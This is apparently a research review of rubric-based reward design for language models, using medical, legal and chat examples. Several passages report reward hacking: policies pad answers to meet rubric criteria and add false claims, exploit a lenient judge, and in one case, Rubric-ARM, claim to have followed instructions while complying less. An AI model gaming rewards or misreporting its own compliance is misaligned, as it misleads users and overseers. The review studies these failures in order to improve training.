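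However, the "rubric-free" judging also followed a standard. The researchers instructed the panel to rate conciseness and relevance separately, pay special attention to factual errors, and rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several mistakes. Many doctors would agree with that trade-off, but the researchers chose it, and no doctor compared the answers. A patient who wanted every possibility listed might have preferred the answers the rubric rewarded, though the loss of factual correctness is harder to defend by any standard.

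To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge must check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the absence of something, such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

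This imbalance arises because a doctor can list the six things that a good answer about fever should mention, but nobody can list every false or distracting thing it might add. A policy trained on such a rubric gains by adding material and loses little if some of it is wrong. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false did not change with the number of criteria met, which suggests that the extra errors came mainly from making more claims.

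All of this evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They did not train a policy on rubrics with more weight on absence criteria to see whether the reversal disappeared. HealthBench offers a comparison, because its physicians gave absence criteria 22.5% of the weight. On HealthBench prompts, the same trained policy lost only 0.24 points in overall rating, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. That fits the explanation, but the two sets of prompts and rubrics differ in other ways.

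### How small points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and graded it on HealthBench with two scores, which they call coverage and appropriateness. Coverage uses the conversation-specific criteria, and appropriateness uses the consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Neither set of criteria was used in training, but the training rubrics are much more similar to the conversation-specific criteria. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

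The trained policy answered the test prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters, roughly four pages, and failed both consensus criteria that applied. One requires emergency referrals not to be so wordy or indirect that they distract the parent from seeking care. The other requires the answer to ask for the missing details that determine whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give separate advice for the likely situations.

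The fever rubric, which gives urgent care 10 of its 20 points, shows how a weighted sum can lead there. The rubrics in this experiment typically had 20 to 30 criteria, so suppose the author adds eight minor ones worth 3 points each, such as room temperature and light clothing. The total is now 44. An answer that meets everything except urgent care scores 34/44, or 0.77, and an answer that only sends the parent to urgent care scores 10/44, or 0.23. Urgent care would need a weight of 34 for the two answers to tie, as they did in the original rubric.

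The minor criteria are also easier to learn. Almost any language model can mention light clothing, but deciding when a fever is an emergency takes medical judgment. In a weighted sum, the points for meeting a criterion don't depend on how hard it is to meet, so the policy can raise its reward fastest by meeting the easy ones.

The researchers could see this incentive before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Recommending an unnecessary and risky test did not lower it.

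### Making criteria stand or fall together

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the policy meets criteria independently of one another, raising the probability of meeting criterion *i* in group *k* increases the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{\tilde{w}_k}{\sum_{\ell} \tilde{w}_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\ j \neq i} p_j$$

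The fraction is the group's share of the total weight, *I<sub>k</sub>* is the set of criteria in the group, and *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability of meeting criterion *j*. Suppose urgent care and fluids form one group in the original fever rubric, with 14 of the 20 points. Under a weighted sum, expected reward rises with the probability of advising fluids at a constant rate of 4/20, or 0.20. Under grouping, learning to advise fluids adds little reward while the policy rarely recommends urgent care. The rate is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 if the policy recommends urgent care in 10% of its answers, and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 if it does so in 90%.

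Grouping alone doesn't guarantee that the better answer scores higher. If the thermometer and the baby's age form the other group, the answer that only sends the parent to urgent care scores 0 because it omits fluids, while the answer that never mentions urgent care still earns 6/20. ProRubric therefore adds a failure clause to each group, describing something that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. This still requires value choices about which criteria belong together and what counts as failure. Here a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made them.

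The researchers compared several rewards, averaging three training runs for each:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
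| Weighted sum plus a criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Making the answers 42% shorter barely helped, so length alone wasn't the problem. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing credit for formatting and duplicates didn't help either. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that the weighted sum caused part of that loss.

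The table doesn't show that groups must be all-or-nothing, since a version that gave partial credit within each group did about as well as ProRubric. Implicit aggregation, which uses a single overall rating, also did about as well, and Gunjal and colleagues had found that it worked somewhat better than the weighted sum. Developers face a trade-off because the weighted sum is the easiest rule for outsiders to check but also seems to be the easiest for a policy to exploit.

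None of these rewards returned appropriateness to its starting level. The rewards still add scores across groups, so including more material still raises the total, and ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy restored most of the appropriateness, but largely by stopping the policy from learning. With a strong penalty, the policy trained on the weighted sum scored 49.3 on appropriateness but only 28.4 on coverage.

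The model avoided the collapse when the researchers instead trained it to copy existing answers, each the highest-scoring of six under the rubric. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and it matched ProRubric on HealthBench overall, but it did worse on tests of medical and scientific knowledge. Picking the best of six answers exploits a rubric's weaknesses far less than hundreds of updates do. The result also depends on the quality of the copied answers.

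### Missing criteria or a bad sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave out important failings, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the way rubrics add up credit. The last two rows of the table suggest both are right. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness rose by 8.2 points after adding one criterion, which requires the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Grouping the original criteria raised it by 8.9 points, and doing both, with ProRubric's rewritten groups, raised it by 17.1. However, the added criterion is almost the same as what the test measures, so its effect on broader quality may be smaller.

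The effect also depends on the subject. On a common set of four general criteria, weighted-sum training lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers couldn't explain the improvement in writing. In science, a criterion might require a full derivation, so just naming a topic earned no reward, but the policy could still gain reward by adding correct material that nobody had asked for.

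The size of the collapse also depends on which model grades the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the figures in the table, measured a medical drop of 28 points, while a model from the same family as the training judge measured 8. In blind comparisons of science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the completeness of the trained policy's answers outweighed their length. Both models preferred the untrained model's medical answers, so that result is firmer. But no physicians graded any of the answers, and experts might disagree about the science answers as sharply as the two models did.

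### Does a more capable policy hack less?

Larger policies exploited the weak judge about as much as the smallest one did. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with that judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These policies got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, as the smallest policy's had.

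In some cases, greater ability made hacking possible. At first, the lenient checker did almost no harm to Phi-3.5-mini, one of the models Arunkumar and colleagues used. After more preparatory training made the model better at the task, the same checker lowered its true reward by 0.087. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' testbed, the policy was slowest to exploit the bonus for a set format, apparently because the format was hard for it to produce. When instructed to use the format, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other traits. A stronger model would presumably have had less trouble.

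These policies are small (4 to 32 billion parameters), and nobody has shown that any of them surpasses the models that checked its work. The experiments show how training magnifies the errors of a judge or a rubric, but not what happens when a policy is more capable than all of its graders. The exploitation rate would then be hard to interpret. If three frontier models rejected a criterion that the training judge had credited, the policy might have exploited an error by the judge, or it might have given a correct answer that the panel failed to recognise.

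## Do the limits of a rubric's authors cap the model trained on it?

Even a perfect judge can only apply the criteria somebody wrote. If a policy becomes better at advising on feverish babies than the paediatrician who wrote the fever rubric, her limits could restrict what it learns from that rubric. Some of her knowledge is hard to put into words, such as how she senses from a parent's message that something is badly wrong. Other points would be easy to write down, but they don't occur to her. Some answers may be better than any she would recommend, but she wouldn't recognise this if she read them.

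### Knowledge that experts can't write down

If experts know more than they can put into a rubric, they should judge answers better by comparing them directly than by scoring them against written criteria. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) tested this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other experts reviewed it.

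The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and judgment, so they knew how good each answer was meant to be. On each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs.

| | Direct comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level answer came out ahead (ties count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
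| Correlation between the intended order and the lawyers' pooled order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Guessing would give 50% in the first row and 0 in the second. The gap in the second row is so large because even modestly accurate comparisons become much more accurate when pooled. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons per task. If each is independently right 67% of the time, the majority will be right 93% of the time. Pooling rubric scores also cancels out the lawyers' individual mistakes, but it leaves any mistake in the rubric itself. When the researchers compared answers from different levels one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

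Length complicates the result, because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Twelve of the lawyers later judged 300 of their pairs again, after the researchers replaced the weaker answer with a version longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of its original advantage over chance was associated with length, and that it would win about 57% of the time if length favoured neither answer. Some of the preference for longer answers may be legitimate, since a longer legal analysis can cover more. But 57% is not far above the rubric's 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of answers and the follow-up didn't repeat the rubric scoring.

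It's also unclear how much of the remaining advantage of comparisons comes from unwritten expertise. Comparing two answers may be easier than scoring one. Less experienced lawyers did better with comparisons too, and the advantage was smallest among the most senior, who presumably have the most unwritten knowledge. Better rubrics might also have narrowed the gap.

Even if unwritten expertise explained the whole gap, a policy could still learn from that expertise. The lawyers used it to pick the better answer, and a developer can train a reward model on such choices or search them for new criteria.

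### Ten out of ten

Suppose the doctors expand the fever rubric to ten criteria worth 2 points each, and the policy becomes good enough to meet all ten. Two of its answers meet every criterion, and one of them also explains which signs mean the parent should call an ambulance instead of driving. None of the doctors thought to include that in the rubric, so both answers score 20/20.

If all sixteen answers in a group score 20/20, the policy learns nothing from that group, as in any tie. If four of them miss one criterion, the other twelve each get an advantage of +0.58, whether or not they mention the ambulance.

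The judge's errors also start to matter more. Suppose all sixteen answers deserve full marks, but the judge misreads the ambulance answer and marks one criterion as unmet. That answer scores 0.9 and gets an advantage of −3.87, while the others get +0.26 each, so a single error trains the policy to avoid its best answer.

An eleventh criterion about the ambulance would separate the two answers, 22/22 to 20/22, but only until the policy learned to meet it every time too. Developers can postpone the problem by choosing hard tasks. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), for example, kept a task only if three frontier models scored below 0.60 on average. But the room for higher scores shrinks as a policy improves in training.

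Chen and colleagues describe a proof by Gupta and colleagues that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some possible measure of true quality that doesn't correlate with the rubric's score. But the proof doesn't show that any doctor or patient cares about that measure. It also concerns a single set of criteria used for every task, which is a good reason to write a separate rubric for each prompt.

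### Why mistakes at the top matter most

A rubric that can't rank the best answers might seem a minor problem if it can still reject the bad ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show that it's a serious one. They start from the formula for training with a KL penalty of strength β, which multiplies an answer's probability by e<sup>r/β</sup>. Rank all the answers that the untrained policy might write by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Suppose the reward uses the same scale but may put the answers in the wrong order. The trained policy's average quality is then

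$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

where *q(u)* is the true quality of the answer with reward *u*. Because e<sup>u/β</sup> grows so fast, the answers with the highest rewards dominate the average. With β = 0.1, over 99% of the trained policy's answers come from the half with the higher rewards. The formula gives these results for a policy that starts at 0.50:

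| What the reward gets wrong | Average quality after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| Ranks the worst half backwards | 0.90 |
| Ranks the best half backwards | 0.60 |
| Ranks everything backwards | 0.10 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation, their term for the damage done by reward hacking, comes mainly from errors among the highest-reward answers.

Their theorem doesn't cover ties, but the same formula applies to them. If two answers get equal rewards, training multiplies both probabilities by the same amount, so their relative odds stay the same. If one in ten of the policy's full-mark answers mentioned the ambulance before training, one in ten still will afterwards. In this simple model, the rubric can raise the share of answers with full marks but can't improve the mix among them.

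### Taking criteria from strong answers

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make rubrics better at telling strong answers apart. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt alone. It then compared two strong answers and added or revised criteria to reflect how they differed. In the longer version, it repeated this several times, each time using the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric.

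One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, a large vein behind the eyes, and each scored 18/20. Only one recommended an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. GPT-4.1 added a criterion for the scan and made several other changes to the rubric, and the scores became 25/27 and 22/27.

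The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each type of rubric and tested it on HealthBench and on the finance part of PRBench. They also checked how often the rubric's scores picked the same winner as GPT-4.1 between two strong answers, counting ties as wrong:

| Rubric | HealthBench | PRBench finance | Strong pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 0.300 | 0.269 | 40.3% |
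| Revised with one pair from a weaker model | 0.291 | 0.269 | 42.2% |
| Revised with one pair from a strong model | 0.316 | 0.284 | 45.8% |
| Revised with four pairs from a strong model | 0.335 | 0.296 | 49.2% |
| Revised with four pairs from a mix of strong models | 0.351 | 0.302 | 47.9% |

On pairs of weaker answers, accuracy was already 66.2% with the first rubric and never rose above 69.8%, so the revisions helped most with strong answers, where accuracy matters according to the theory. In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then quickly got worse. Policies trained on the most revised rubrics also got worse, but much later.

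GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the head-to-head comparisons between policies, so those results partly measure how well a policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The benchmark scores are better evidence because human experts wrote the criteria, which were not used in training.

The method helps a rubric author who forgot the scan, but only if at least one of the available answers mentions it. The policy here was much weaker than the models that supplied the answers. A frontier policy has no stronger models to supply them, though its own best answers may still differ in useful ways.

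### Answers that experts can't improve

When OpenAI built HealthBench, it asked physicians to write their own answers to the benchmark's conversations or to improve answers from its models, then scored the results with the HealthBench rubrics. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, while answers that physicians wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians' answers. DHInsights' *OpenAI creates HealthBench, a tool to evaluate healthcare AI chat models* (2025) adds that the physicians' versions were no longer significantly better than the newer models' answers. It also reports that physicians had outperformed the 2024 models, which agrees with The Decoder's account only if it refers to the edited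 answers.

A later benchmark suggests the same conclusion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. OpenAI built both the benchmark and the top-scoring system, although it deliberately included many conversations that were hard for models.

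Physicians may still be able to recognise a better answer despite these results. Removing a misleading sentence improves an answer but doesn't raise its score if no criterion covers that sentence. OpenAI also acknowledges that physicians don't usually write long chat replies, and rubrics that mostly reward what an answer includes favour thorough answers. A physician editing an answer can also forget points that she would have listed in a rubric. On the full benchmark, o3 scored only 0.60, so physicians had listed many things that its answers lacked.

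In the experiments, models' answers met physician-written criteria better than physicians' own answers did. This doesn't show that rubric rewards were responsible, because the models also learned from enormous amounts of text and from other kinds of training.

Testing recognition directly is much harder. Before OpenAI launched the clinicians' product, physicians tried it in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. That 99.6% would include any response whose mistake no physician could spot.

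### A correct answer that the rubric marks down

The opposite mistake is to reject a good answer because it looks unfamiliar. Suppose a model writes the fever rubric from a single reference answer, which sends the parent to urgent care. The policy instead tells the parent to call a local service that sends a doctor to the home within the hour. This may be better advice for a family without a car, but it scores 10/20 because it meets the other three criteria and fails the one worth 10 points.

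If the other fifteen answers in the group follow the reference and score 20/20, the home-visit answer gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as the misread answer above. Training therefore makes the policy less likely to give the better advice.

*MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark based on Chinese online medical consultations, rejects simple matching with a reference answer because several replies can be clinically appropriate. A model drafts each rubric from the case and the original doctor's reply. Physicians then point out missing criteria and wrong weights, and the model revises the rubric until they request no more changes. This review will help only if one of the physicians thinks of home visits; otherwise the rubric will still penalise that answer.

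Another approach is to count an answer's errors instead of what it gets right. Chen and colleagues describe such a method by Ikezogwo and colleagues, based on the idea that when a question has many right answers, the wrong ones are easier to list. The home-visit answer would then lose no points unless a weak judge mistook its unfamiliar recommendation for an error.

### Could a policy still surpass its authors?

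An author's limits probably don't impose a hard cap, because a person can set a test that they couldn't pass. The physician experiments support this, since the models outscored physicians on criteria that physicians had written. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the policy also improved under a judge that was no better than the policy had been before training. But this kind of improvement stops once the policy's answers meet every criterion, because a brilliant answer then earns the same reward as an adequate one.

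Several authors can also know more than any one of them, though pooling their lists can't add a point that none of them knows. Suppose each doctor has a 60% chance of thinking of the ambulance advice. If three doctors write lists independently, the chance that all three forget it is 0.4<sup>3</sup>, or about 6%. The comparison of clinical reasoning mentioned above had a second clinician check every rubric for missing criteria and describes the result as "specialty consensus", but one extra reader is too few to justify that term. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, drawing the pairs from a mix of models instead of one raised the HealthBench score from 0.335 to 0.351, so variety seems to help a little.

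Criteria can also name outcomes instead of methods. Urgent care and the home visit would both meet the criterion "A clinician examines the baby within the hour", as would options that the author never considered. But this makes the judge's job harder, because deciding whether a plan will get the baby examined in time takes knowledge of local services and some sense of what tired parents will do. A policy could also learn to promise the outcome without offering a workable way to reach it. Outcome criteria are safest where the outcome can be checked without relying on the judge's opinion, such as by running the policy's code.

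The limits of a rubric's authors restrict what the reward can distinguish more directly than they restrict what the policy can do. The policy can surpass the authors at meeting criteria they understand. If it surpasses them in ways they didn't list or wouldn't recognise, the rubric doesn't reward the improvement and may penalise it.

### How could anyone test this?

An experiment called sandwiching could test this. Non-experts supervise a model on a task they couldn't do well themselves, and experts who took no part in the supervision then check the results. The model starts out between the two groups in ability, hence the name. For the fever question, parents without medical training would write one set of rubrics and paediatricians would write another. Developers would train a policy on each set, and different paediatricians would compare the two policies without knowing which was which.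 If the policy trained on the parents' rubrics did nearly as well, an author's lack of expertise would matter less than it seems to.

One experiment by Gunjal and colleagues comes close to testing this, with a small model writing the rubrics. On HealthBench, rubrics that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote without reference answers produced almost three-quarters of the gain over holistic judgment that physicians' rubrics did. That is encouraging, but a stronger model did the judging, and no physicians examined the resulting answers. Goel and colleagues did have experts check the trained model's work, but their criteria came from published papers, so the underlying ideas came from experts too.

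An easier test is to hold some criteria out of training. A developer could train on seven of the ten fever criteria and see whether the policy also improves on the other three. If it does, it has probably learned something about good advice in general. The HealthBench scores reported by Zhang and colleagues are a test of this kind. The rubrics revised with strong answers passed it, but a preference-based reward model in the same study did not. Adding comparisons of a stronger model's answers to the reward model's training data raised the policy's win rate from 26.8% to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score stayed at about 0.303. GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers more often, even though they didn't meet more of the physicians' criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell sharply on criteria that weren't used in training.

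Held-out criteria work well for finding what one author forgot and another remembered, but they can't reveal what both would miss. If the same doctor wrote all ten fever criteria, her blind spots affect the test as well as the training.

Only later outcomes can show that the experts themselves were wrong. Chen and colleagues describe work by a different team that compared rubric scores with conversion rates, the share of potential customers who go on to buy. Some rubric dimensions correlated strongly with conversion, while others had almost no relation to it and diluted the useful ones in the total score. Agreement between graders would not have revealed this, because graders can agree perfectly on whether an answer has a quality that doesn't affect conversion.

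But outcomes can also be a misleading measure of quality. Yang and colleagues decided against judging legal briefs by who won the case, because the facts or clear law can decide a case regardless of how good the brief is. In medicine, patients may ignore good advice or recover despite bad advice.

Outcomes also take a long time to collect when the harm is rare. If one baby in 1,000 comes to serious harm under the usual advice and one in 2,000 under the policy's unfamiliar advice, a trial would need about 47,000 families in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

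## Can models write and revise the rubrics, and whose judgment is it then?

If a rubric stops helping once the policy meets every criterion, someone has to keep writing new ones. Experts are slow and expensive. HealthBench's 262 physicians covered 5,000 conversations, or about 19 each. At that rate, a training set of 110,000 prompts would need about 5,800 physicians.

Fixed rubrics also become outdated as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chemistry question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds an irrelevant remark about solubility, another adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and both get full marks. The second addition is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater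 milky, but Rezaei and colleagues treat it as a good quality that the rubric misses. A new criterion that rewarded this claim would teach the policy to repeat the mistake.

A model can write new criteria in seconds, even in the middle of training. Those criteria may still rest on human judgment, depending on what the model bases them on.

### Rubrics in bulk

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, describe an automatic process that produced rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following:

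1. A model reads the question, a reference answer and some general principles for good rubrics. It writes 3 to 25 criteria with weights from 0 to 10.
2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produce lists in this way, and a model merges them.
3. A model compares two of the highest-scoring answers and adds stricter criteria that separate them, much as Zhang and colleagues did.

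The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on medical prompts with rubrics from each stage. The untrained model scored 22.8 on HealthBench and 50.3 on LLMEval-Med, another medical test.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly by GPT-5.1 | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With a reference answer and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Merged from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
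| With stricter criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every stage helped, but the simplest rubrics produced most of the gain on both tests. When the policy first learned to copy 30,000 selected answers by GPT-5.1, its HealthBench score reached 69.3, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5. But on GPQA-Diamond's science questions, the best version of the policy scored 58.5, compared with 85.7 for GPT-5. The policy had probably learned to write the kind of answer that medical rubrics reward, without knowing as much as GPT-5.

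No expert approves the individual criteria, but people still make value choices through the instructions. Li and colleagues tell the rubric-writing model to treat the reference answer as "authoritative context", so whoever wrote that answer has a large say in the rubric. They also tell the merging model to keep the higher weight when two lists give the same criterion different weights. This sounds cautious, but it can reverse a ranking on which the models agree. Suppose two models write the fever rubric:

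| | Urgent care | Fluids | Thermometer | Baby's age | Last three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Merged | 10 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |

Under either model's rubric, the answer that only sends the parent to urgent care scores higher than the answer that covers everything else, but under the merged rubric it scores lower.

The judge's weaknesses shape the rubrics too. Adding criteria with negative weights lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge's poor accuracy on such criteria, so they used only positive weights. That may be the right choice for this judge, but it means a rubric can't deduct points for dangerous advice.

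### Criteria that change during training

Rezaei and colleagues keep a rubric written by people and have a model add to it at every step of training:

1. The current policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and an earlier version of the policy writes eight more.
2. The model o3-mini compares the answers in eight pairs, one from each version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
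3. The model removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, grades the current answers with the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

If the fever policy had started opening its answers with "This is the most important advice you'll read today", the comparison could reveal the habit and produce a criterion against it.

A short proof supports the idea. Suppose that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum over some complete set of criteria, and that the rubric contains only part of the set. Then

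$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

Here *g<sub>U</sub>* is the change the true reward would make to the policy's parameters, and *g<sub>R</sub>* is the change the rubric reward makes. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters, and the last term is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion therefore tightens the limit on how far training can go wrong. But the proof assumes that the existing weights are right, and it covers only additions that belong in the complete set, so it doesn't apply to the false claim about limewater.

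The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general and expert questions. They tested two versions of the method, which differ in which earlier policy supplies the comparison answers:

| Test | Human rubrics only | With added criteria, two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out human rubrics, general questions | 61.0 | 62.7 and 63.2 |
| Held-out human rubrics, expert questions | 39.2 | 41.4 and 41.5 |
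| AlpacaEval (chat), win rate | 46.4 | 54.0 and 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.0 | 31.5 and 30.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.2 | 37.6 and 38.1 |

The first two rows matter most here because their rubrics contain only criteria written by people. The model's additions raised the policy's scores on these human standards, which it hadn't trained on, but only by about two points. Comparing answers also worked better than having o3-mini derive criteria from one answer at a time, a method that scored 48.1 on AlpacaEval.

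The human criteria lose influence as the rubric grows. The general rubrics had 10.4 criteria on average, so if new criteria carry the same weight as old ones, eight additions account for about 43% of the score. New criteria can also overturn a trade-off even if nobody edits the original ones. In the fever rubric, the urgent care criterion has a weight of 11, which narrowly outweighs the rest combined. If a new 2-point criterion is met only by the answer that never mentions urgent care, that answer wins by 12 to 11.

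Such a rubric would also be hard to publish. The method adds eight criteria for each of 1,500 general prompts on each of three passes through the data, for a total of about 36,000, compared with 15,528 that people wrote. It discards each set of additions after one update.

### Borrowing from documents and other rubrics

A model can also base its criteria on evidence it looks up. *DR Tulu* (2025) applies evolving rubrics to "deep research", in which the policy searches the web and writes a long answer with citations. The rubrics can change as the searches return new information. The policy's instructions require it to support every non-trivial claim with retrieved text and cite only passages the search returned.

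If a new guideline lowers the temperature at which a young baby needs urgent care, a rubric written last year would mark the new advice as wrong, but one that draws on current documents can include the change. The judgment in the updated rubric comes from the guideline committee, provided that the search finds the guideline and not a parenting blog. If the evidence comes from the policy's own searches, searching badly could also lower the standard the policy has to meet.

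The results don't show how much the evolving rubrics contribute. Li and colleagues list DR Tulu's 8-billion-parameter model at 50.2 on HealthBench, slightly above GPT-4.1 at 47.9, but the two models also differ in training data and use of search.

*RubricRAG* (2026) instead lets a model look up rubrics that physicians wrote for other HealthBench questions when it writes a rubric for a new one. A few thousand expert rubrics can then influence many more prompts. But a doctor's judgment about a toddler with a fever may not suit a newborn with one, and the model selects which cases are similar enough.

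### Training a model to write rubrics

Developers can also train the model that writes the rubrics. Rubric-ARM, which *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* uses for comparison, trains a rubric generator and a judge together. Its first training examples come from a larger model that is given a preferred and a rejected answer and proposes criteria to distinguish them. The generator then learns to predict such criteria from the prompt alone.

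Rubric-ARM was the most accurate of the earlier rubric-based systems at predicting preferences, but a policy trained on its reward with GRPO learned to claim that it had followed instructions. On an instruction-following test, 56 of its 541 answers explicitly included this claim, compared with one before training, while actual compliance fell from 77.0% to 73.8%. The policy's score on a chat benchmark judged by preference rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but most of that gain disappeared after adjusting for style.

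The same paper introduces ReVeR, whose generator sees only the instruction and sorts its criteria into "hard rules", which an answer must satisfy, and "principles", which it can satisfy to a degree. The generator first learned from a larger model's rubrics. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding a rubric whenever it led the judge to score the preferred answer strictly above the rejected one. They compared the generator's criteria with rubrics that experts had written from the same instructions:

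| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy, average of 11 tests | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Match with expert rubrics, chat (F1) | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| Match with expert rubrics, instruction following (F1) | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Hard rules as a share of criteria, chat | 48.2% | 37.8% |
| Hard rules as a share of criteria, instruction following | 66.1% | 52.5% |

So the rubrics became slightly better at predicting which answer people or models preferred, but noticeably less like rubrics experts would write. Many of the expert criteria that disappeared were explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, while the new principles were about general qualities such as accuracy.

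The generator's reward explains much of this. A criterion about Spanish can't separate two answers that are both in Spanish, so including it earns the generator nothing. Likewise, if both answers in every training pair recommended urgent care for the baby, the generator could drop urgent care from the fever rubric without losing reward. A policy trained on that rubric would then get no credit for the most important advice.

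The match scores are probably somewhat too low, because a sensible criterion that the expert left out counts as a mistake. The change did not clearly harm policies trained on the rewards. Their average scores fell from 57.9 to 57.4 with direct preference optimisation and rose from 56.6 to 57.4 with GRPO. But those tests measured instruction following and chat preferences, and no experts assessed the answers.

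### Tracing the human judgment

Every method above retains some human input, but the input differs in kind and in how directly it affects the score:

| Method | What the rubric writer works from | Whose judgment survives |
|---|---|---|
| RubricHub | A reference answer and strong answers from models | That of whoever wrote the reference answer, and of the researchers who set the merging rules |
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | A human rubric and pairs of the policy's answers | The human authors', alongside o3-mini's |
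| DR Tulu | Retrieved documents | The documents' authors', as a model selects and reads them |
| Rubric-ARM | Preferred and rejected answers | The raters', without their reasons |
| ReVeR | The instruction, after training on preferences | The larger model's and the raters' |

The raters can also be models. ReVeR's training data include UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences from AI feedback. In such cases, one model's preferences shape another model's rubric, and no one involved has to know the subject the rubric covers.

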